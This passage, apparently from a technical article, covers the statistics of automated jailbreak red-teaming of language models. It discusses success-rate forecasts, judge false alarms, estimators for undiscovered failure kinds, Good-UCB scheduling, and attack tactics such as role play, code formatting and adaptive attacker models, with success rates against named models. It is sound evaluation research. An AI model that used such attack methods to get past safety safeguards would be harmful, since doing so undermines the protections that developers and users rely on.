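With π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, these values are 0.1, −0.3 and 3.7. Their average equals the true chance of exceeding the bound even if the prediction is wrong. If the true chance is 20%, for example, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.8 × −0.3 + 0.2 × 3.7), which is 0.2. A good prediction lowers the variance, though not by much when misses are rare. A perfect prediction lowers it from 0.39 to 0.36 when the true chance is 10%, and from 1.75 to 1 when the true chance is 50%.

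The budget rule limits average use over all the tasks so far, so calls left over from tasks that need few can go to later tasks that need more. In tests on software, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks, the bounds held for close to the intended 90%. A simpler weighted method's bounds held more often than they needed to, because they were too high to be informative. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest that the method could also predict when unsafe behaviour occurs, but they didn't test it on jailbreaks.

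### False alarms add up

All these methods use the judge's verdicts without correcting for errors. An error rate that hardly matters for a single attempt can account for most of the result after many attempts.

If the judge wrongly reports a success on 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 failed attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

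| False alarms per failed attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% |

In the example with two groups of goals, a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the measured success rate at 100 attempts from 55% to 83%. On the hard goals, 1,000 attempts produce on average one real success and about ten false alarms, so about ten of every eleven reported successes are false.

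Missed successes do less harm. If the judge misses one real success in five, a goal with p = 0.1 has a measured success rate of 0.08 per attempt, and 100 attempts will still almost always produce at least one recorded success.

False alarms also distort the forecasts. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the target and the judge as one system, so p includes the judge's mistakes. If false alarms are random, the forecast rises towards 100% with more attempts, even for an unbreakable target. For Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B at 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER forecast both figures to within about a point, so it predicted each judge's verdicts well, but this doesn't show which judge was right. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* likewise says that fewer false positives from its classifier would show the power law more accurately at large N.

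Real judges' mistakes are correlated. If a judge always misreads one kind of refusal, some goals produce a false alarm on the first attempt and others never do. The errors then accumulate more slowly than in the table, but repeating attempts doesn't reveal them.

Showing that a judge is accurate enough for a long test takes a lot of labelling. To keep false alarms to 1% of unbroken goals over 100 attempts, the judge's false-alarm rate per attempt must be about 0.01%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would have to check about 30,000 harmless responses and find no false alarms. Having a person check each reported success, and resuming the goal if the report is wrong, takes much less labelling. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts on each of 100 unbroken goals would produce about 100 reports to check.

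### When the forecasts fail

SABER assumes that attempts on the same goal are independent and have the same chance of success. If the attack sends the same prompt each time and the target always gives the same answer, 100 attempts reveal no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that 100 attempts had produced only ten different responses. In the paper's main experiments the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every response was different. A high ratio doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, because a hundred differently worded refusals would also score 1.00.

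Attackers who learn from the target's answers break the assumption in the other direction, because their later attempts can be better than their first. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested attacker models that could change their approach after each reply. These attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent first turns would succeed about 14% of the time if each had a 1% chance, and never if each had no chance. The conversational attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested also search more widely when the budget is larger, so the curve from a ten-call version may not match the first ten calls of the curve from a fifty-call version.

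A forecast also covers only the attack that produced it. On GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench's own classifier judged that ADV-LLM broke 75.2% of goals with 1,000 attempts, while Jailbreak-R1 broke 83.7% with 20. Even an accurate forecast from ADV-LLM's results would not have predicted Jailbreak-R1's. Similarly, *Adaptive Adversaries* found that pooling three attacker models produced up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best single model. Success curves also can't be used to estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

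A new set of goals also requires a new forecast. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of goals with one attack, target and judge, and Davidov and colleagues derive their bounds by assuming that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. A list with more requests about bioweapons and fewer for insults would probably have a larger share of hard goals, so a forecast from the old list would be too high.

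The target can change too. Making 159,000 attempts (1,000 on each of 159 goals) takes days or weeks, and in that time the developer may update the model, add a filter or suspend the account. The tester can check for a change by repeating some of the original attempts. If 100 attempts per goal broke 60% of goals last month and break 40% now, the old forecast of 84% at 1,000 attempts no longer applies. If α were still 0.4, the new forecast would be 76%, but an update that blocks the attack completely on some goals also changes α, so the tester has to fit the curve again.

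## Finding different failures instead of the same one again

These forecasts estimate how often a known attack will succeed. A developer who wants to fix the target model also needs to know how many different weaknesses it has, which a high success rate doesn't reliably indicate.

Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts and 80 succeed. The 80 successes fall into 12 kinds of failure, and the four most common kinds account for 69 of them. Using only the most successful attack might have nearly doubled the successes, to 150, but covered just two or three kinds of failure. A scheduler that counts every success equally moves towards this narrower coverage, because repeating a known failure is the safest way to get another success.

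To calculate failure coverage, a tester has to work out how many kinds of failure have been found and how many exist. The number found depends on how the tester groups failures. Nobody knows how many kinds exist, so the tester has to estimate that number.

### What counts as a different failure

One way to group failures is by the policy they violate. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which include violent crimes, privacy and defamation. These categories show which harms get past the target's defences but not how. Grouping by attack family, such as role play or disguised wording, comes closer to identifying what a developer would repair.

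A tester can also group failures by meaning. One program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A second program then uses the embeddings to sort the texts into clusters. Hu and colleagues first discard prompts whose wording overlaps too much with an earlier success, then count topics this way within each policy category.

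The choice of grouping can change the count of different failures a hundredfold. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,552 successes in one test of Llama-3-70B, each combining a goal with a tactic for disguising or staging it.

| What counts as one kind | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
| Each successful attempt | 1,552 |
| Each different tactic | 1,414 |
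| Each different goal | 1,321 |
| Each cluster of similar goals | 14 |
| Each family of similar tactics | 9 |

The clustering program ignored any group with fewer than 15 members, so a kind of failure that appeared only once or twice can't be among the 14 clusters or the nine families. Rare failures are the most important ones to find when testing for variety, and they also provide most of the information about what the test has missed.

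### Estimating how many kinds remain

Software testers have the same problem. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks, but after a week nobody knows how many bugs are left. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, pointed out that ecologists had spent decades on an equivalent question, which is how to estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of captured animals. In Böhme's framework, each test input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. The rare species in the sample are the best guide to those still missing, because the missing ones must mostly be even rarer.

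Let n be the number of attempts, f₁ the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once, and f₂ the number that appeared exactly twice. Suppose that of the 12 kinds in the example, five appeared once and three appeared twice. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind:

f₁/n = 5/200 = 2.5%.

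This is because any one of the 200 attempts, had it come last, would have revealed a new kind only if no other attempt had produced that kind. Exactly five attempts meet that condition.

If we count only successes, the estimate is 5/80, so about 6% of further successes would be of a new kind. The earlier figure is also correct, but it uses a different denominator.

*Chao's estimator* gives the total number of kinds:

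12 + f₁²/(2f₂) = 12 + 25/6 ≈ 16.

The formula comes from treating the rare kinds as equally common. If each appears λ times on average, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Five kinds appeared once and three appeared twice, so λ/2 = 3/5 and λ = 1.2. The number that never appeared is 5/1.2, or about four. If some of the rare kinds are much rarer than others, more than four are probably missing, so Chao's estimate is best read as a minimum. On this estimate, failure coverage is at most about 74%.

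The two results also help a tester decide whether to continue. Each attempt has a 2.5% chance of finding one of the four missing kinds, or about 0.6% for each kind. Another 200 attempts would have about a 70% chance of finding each one, so the tester could expect to find about three of the four.

Small samples make these estimates fragile. If one of the five rarest kinds had appeared a second time, Chao's total would be 14. If one of the three that appeared twice had appeared only once, it would be 21. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove a margin of error for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of a new kind is no higher than

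f₁/n + (1 + √2)√[ln(4/δ)/n].

At 95% confidence, this gives a limit of 38% in the example, and reducing the added margin to 2.5 points would take about 41,000 attempts. The formula allows for the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller.

Grouping affects the estimates even more than it affects the count. Here are the same 80 successes, assuming that no two had the same wording and that they fall into six policy categories with at least three successes in each.

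| Grouping | Kinds found | Once | Twice | Chance that the next attempt is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40% | no estimate |
| Kind of weakness | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2.5% | 16 |
| Policy category | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |

Depending on the grouping, a tester could use this table to claim that the search had hardly begun or that it was complete. Choosing the grouping before the test prevents this. Grouping also affects the results in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies both estimators to ordinary model outputs. It groups texts by wording, so paraphrases count as separate kinds and inflate f₁. The paper therefore treats its novelty estimates as upper limits.

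### What a learning scheduler does to the estimates

Both estimators assume that every attempt is an independent draw by the same method. This is true if the tester picks combinations of attack and goal at random throughout the test, but not if a scheduler that learns picks them.

If a scheduler returns to whatever has just worked, each of the five kinds of failure that appeared once soon appears again, and both f₁ and the Good–Turing estimate fall to zero. But the scheduler has only repeated known failures, and the attacks it neglected may be as likely as before to reveal new ones. A scheduler that avoids everything it has already found causes the opposite error. Few kinds appear twice, so f₁ stays high and there always seem to be more to find.

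Böhme found that the estimators worked reasonably well even for AFL, a popular fuzzer that builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. The bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. But those tests ran on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, so a red-teamer with a few hundred attempts can't rely on the bias shrinking.

Ecologists also search adaptively, for example by looking harder around a spot where they have found a rare plant. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that they correct for the resulting bias with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the same weighting by selection probability that Davidov and colleagues use. The paper says that researchers still need to develop and test similar corrections for adaptive software testing.

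A simpler remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random attempts. The tester can use 150 attempts on any schedule, then try 50 combinations drawn at random and count how many reveal a kind of failure that the first 150 missed. If two do, a random attempt had about a 4% chance of finding a new kind when the scheduled part ended. This estimate is valid whichever schedule the tester used. If none of the 50 reveals a new kind, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance was below about 6%. The drawback is that the random attempts will probably produce fewer successes than scheduled ones would have.

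### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered failure

A 2.5% chance per attempt applies only to the tester's own attempts. If the tester's attacks hit a weakness once in 200 attempts, ordinary users could hit it every day or never.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same fraction to users. They treat each report from a beta test as a random draw from the people who use the software. If there are n reports and s defects were reported exactly once, they propose s/n as an upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. On average the bound is too high, because some of the defects reported once are fairly common and just happened to appear only once.

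You can apply the result without knowing how many defects exist or how people use the software. The reports must be independent and come from the same population that will use the released version, and every encounter must be counted. If a bug tracker keeps only one entry per defect, s equals n and the bound is 100%. Red-team attempts don't meet the sampling condition because they come from a chosen attack library and a scheduler. Reports from a model's users would fit better if someone had grouped them by kind of failure.

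The estimate s/n can also fall below the true probability, so it is not a strict upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, this rose to 89%. A developer who wants 95% confidence for a particular release has to add a margin of error.

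One software defect can hide another, as when a crash on the first screen stops users from reaching a fault on the second. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this doesn't weaken the bound, because anything behind an undiscovered defect can affect only the users who reach that defect. However, they claim the bound only for the version tested. Retraining a model to remove known failures creates a new version, and the estimate then needs new reports.

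### Sending the next attempt where something new is likely

Good–Turing estimates can also guide the schedule. Bubeck and colleagues worked on power grids, where operators have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could cause a blackout. Several programs could each supply faults to simulate, but simulating the same dangerous fault twice was useless, so the researchers wanted a rule for choosing which program to use next.

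Their algorithm, *Good-UCB*, has the same form as the ordinary UCB bandit but replaces the success rate with the estimated chance of a new discovery. If uᵢ is the number of kinds that source i has produced exactly once and no other source has produced at all, the algorithm chooses the source with the highest value of

uᵢ/nᵢ + c√[ln(4t)/nᵢ],

where nᵢ is the number of times it has used that source, t is the number of the coming attempt, and c sets the amount of exploration.

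Suppose the 200 attempts in the example used three attacks, and let c = 0.1.

| Attack | Attempts | Successes | Kinds it alone found, once | Estimated chance of a new kind | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 120 | 66 (55%) | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Code format | 50 | 10 (20%) | 3 | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| Scrambled text | 30 | 4 (13%) | 1 | 3.3% | 8.1% |

An algorithm that chooses by success rate would probably pick role play again. Good-UCB picks the code format, which succeeds much less often but is about seven times as likely to find a new kind of failure. If the next attempt repeats one of the three kinds of failure that only the code format had found, the code format's score drops to 7.5% and Good-UCB switches to scrambled text.

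This tendency to move on makes early mistakes less harmful than in an ordinary bandit problem, where successes lost to a bad choice can't be recovered. A tester who neglects a productive attack can still use it later to find the same failures, so the gap between Good-UCB and a perfect schedule eventually closes.

Bubeck and colleagues compared Good-UCB with even rotation in an idealised case, where every source draws from the same large number of equally likely outcomes and no two sources share an interesting one. Suppose that 50% of one source's outcomes are interesting and 10% of each of two others', and that the search continues until less than 5% of any source's outcomes are both interesting and undiscovered. If each source has N possible outcomes, the best schedule takes

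N[ln(50/5) + ln(10/5) + ln(10/5)] ≈ 3.7N

draws. Good-UCB approaches this figure as N grows. Rotation takes 3N ln(50/5), or about 6.9N, because it keeps drawing from the two poorer sources after they have little left to give.

The guarantees are much weaker in a short test. The proof uses c ≈ 4.18, which would give role play a bonus of 99 percentage points in the example. A bonus that size is so much larger than the estimates that the algorithm splits its attempts almost evenly. Even with only three sources, the proven limit on how far Good-UCB can fall behind the best schedule exceeds the total number of attempts until about the 16,000th attempt.

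The proofs also assume that no two sources can produce the same kind of failure, but different jailbreak attacks often do. Bubeck and colleagues report that the algorithm still did well in experiments that broke this assumption. When sources overlap, always choosing the one most likely to give something new is no longer guaranteed to be best, though the loss can be small. In their counterexample, this strategy finds an average of 1.40 items in two draws, while a better one finds 1.44.

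No one appears to have published a test of Good-UCB on a language model. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts fuzzing to models that handle images as well as text, offers only ordinary UCB and epsilon-greedy for choosing among its options. Using Good-UCB on jailbreaks would require a judge that assigns each success to a kind before the next attempt. If the judge wrongly labeled repeated successes from one attack as new kinds, Good-UCB would keep choosing that attack.

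### Exploring and exploiting with the same material

Zymet and colleagues at Capital One, a bank, tested how much the amount of exploration affects what a search finds. They started from WildTeaming, an earlier method that randomly combines goals and tactics from a public collection of about 50,500 goals and 13,300 tactics. With one tactic per goal, there are about 670 million combinations, far too many to treat each as a separate bandit option.

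Adaptive Instruction Composition uses the meaning of each combination to predict whether it will work. Before each attempt, it samples 500 combinations at random and converts them into embeddings. A small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. As in Thompson sampling, the method then draws a random score for each combination based on its estimate and uncertainty, and picks the combination with the highest score. An attacker model writes the prompt, the target answers, a safety classifier judges the answer, and the network learns from the verdict. Each verdict also changes the estimates for combinations with similar meanings.

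A single setting controls how much the method explores. A high value makes the random draws vary widely, so the method often tries unfamiliar combinations, while a low value keeps it close to what has worked. These are the results from 10,000 attempts with each method on Llama-3-70B.

| | Random combination | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 876 (8.8%) | 1,552 (15.5%) | 4,500 (45.0%) |
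| Different goals among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity between attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |
| Average similarity between goals | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Clusters of similar goals | – | 14 | 24 |

The similarity scores come from comparing the embeddings of every pair of successes, and higher scores mean less variety.

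The exploiting setting had nearly three times as many successes as the exploring one but covered fewer goals. It achieved each goal about four times on average, while the exploring setting rarely achieved one twice. Exploring took 7.6 attempts per different goal, compared with 9.5 for exploiting and 11.6 for random combination. Exploiting was clearly the best at finding different tactics.

The cluster counts also favour exploiting, but they are hard to compare because many more groups will reach the minimum of 15 members with 4,500 successes than with 1,552. Zymet and colleagues say that the 24 clusters were narrower in meaning than the 14, covered a similar range of harms, and leaned more towards medical and health topics. Clustering equal-sized random samples from the two settings would have made the comparison fairer.

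Average similarity has a different weakness as a measure of coverage. It barely changes when a test finds a rare failure, because a single failure of a new kind among 100 successful attacks affects only 2% of the pairs.

The exploiting search's successes became less varied as it learned. On Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the average similarity between goals rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last group of successes. In the exploring setting, similarity stayed between about 0.15 and 0.16. Exploiting had the highest success rate on Mistral-7B, at 56.7%, compared with 36.3% for exploring and 25.2% for random combination.

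The network in Zymet and colleagues' method learns only from the judge's verdict, although they describe the method as optimising success and diversity together. Variety comes indirectly, from exploration and from a rule that blocks any exact combination that has already succeeded, so the same goal with a slightly different tactic still counts as a new success.

Combining more tactics in each attempt added variety with a smaller loss of successes. With three tactics per attempt instead of one, exploiting on Mistral-7B had 5% fewer successes but covered 40% more goals, although the exploration setting also differed between the two runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, where the setting was the same, using three tactics led to a third fewer successes but covered 43% more goals. All the targets were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are dated, and the trade-off may differ on stronger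 models.

### Pooling attacker models

Using several attacker models is another way to get variety. The gain of up to 2.4 times mentioned earlier comes from the abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A revised version puts the gain at 1.7 to 2.2 times and adds that the three attackers had three times the budget.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the target assesses a supplier and the attacker controls one answer on the questionnaire. Each pairing had five attempts per scenario, of up to 15 rounds each.

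Successes counted as duplicates only if they had identical text and came from the same scenario. By that standard the pool had no duplicates, since its totals equal the sums of the three attackers' separate totals. The published results can also be counted by scenario, which comes closer to counting weaknesses.

| Target | Unique texts: best attacker | Unique texts: all three | Scenarios broken: best attacker | Scenarios broken: all three |
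|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

Pooling added no new scenarios on Opus, one on GPT-5.4 and three on Gemini. It added more unique texts, but fewer than the extra budget would suggest. With three times as many attempts, the same success rate and no repeats, the best attacker would have produced about 45 unique texts on Opus, 48 on GPT-5.4 and 72 on Gemini, in each case more than the pool produced.

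Some of the added scenarios may also have come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of attackers. One of the three scenarios that pooling added on Gemini involves an AI merchant in a game. The Opus attacker had failed to break this scenario in five attempts, but succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts in a later experiment. It also broke the supplier scenario on GPT-5.4 in 2 of 15 attempts, after all three attackers had failed there in the first experiment.

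Pooling still has a practical advantage because a tester doesn't know beforehand which attacker will be best. Against Gemini, the Gemini attacker had the most successes, but the Opus attacker broke the most scenarios. A fair test would give the pool the same total budget as each single attacker and count kinds of failure instead of texts.

### Minimum quotas and what they cost

A tester can also require a minimum number of attempts in every category. This guarantees that no category goes untested, but it moves attempts away from the categories where success is most likely.

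Let p* be the success rate in the easiest category, pᵢ the rate in category i, and m the minimum number of attempts for each. Compared with spending everything on the easiest category, the quota costs

m × [the sum of (p* − pᵢ) over all categories]

successes on average. Suppose there are 500 attempts and five categories with success rates of 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 2%. After meeting the quota, the tester spends whatever remains on the easiest category.

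| Minimum per category | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success in the hardest category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 20 | 266 | 33% |
| 50 | 216 | 64% |
| 100 | 132 | 87% |

A quota of 20 reduces the number of successes by 11% and would usually find a failure in four of the five categories. Equal shares reduce it by 56% but make it likely that the test finds a failure in the fifth as well. Attempts in a hard category are informative even if none succeed. After 100 random attempts with no successes, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate there is below about 3%, whereas without any attempts the tester couldn't rule out any rate.

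Requiring a minimum number of successes takes many more attempts. Five successes in the hardest category would take 250 attempts on average, half the budget, and an unbreakable category would use all of it. Such a rule therefore also needs a cap on attempts.

Hu and colleagues divided their prompts equally when testing Llama-3.1-8B, with 20,000 for each of the 14 policy categories. They counted a category as covered only if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded, and a prompt succeeded only if the judge found all five of the target's answers unsafe. Nine categories met this threshold. A category with a 9% success rate would not have counted as covered despite having 1,800 successful prompts, so their coverage score measures how easily the target fails in each category more than whether it fails there at all.

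Increasing variety within a category also lowers the success rate. When Hu and colleagues told the attacker model to avoid the topics of earlier successes, the average number of topics per category rose from 196 to 225, but the success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3% and the number of covered categories fell from nine to eight. Training the attacker model gave a better tradeoff. Training on a random selection of successful prompts produced a 56.2% success rate and 182 topics, while training on a selection with the near-duplicates removed produced a 52.5% success rate and 346 topics.

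Policy quotas don't stop a tester from exploiting the same weakness in every category, such as by filling all 14 quotas with role-play attacks. Setting a quota for each combination of category and attack family would prevent this, but 14 categories and nine families make 126 combinations, and 20 attempts on each would take 2,520. With a smaller budget, the tester could set separate quotas for categories and families, and count each attempt towards both. Twenty attempts per category would then take 280, enough for about 31 per family.
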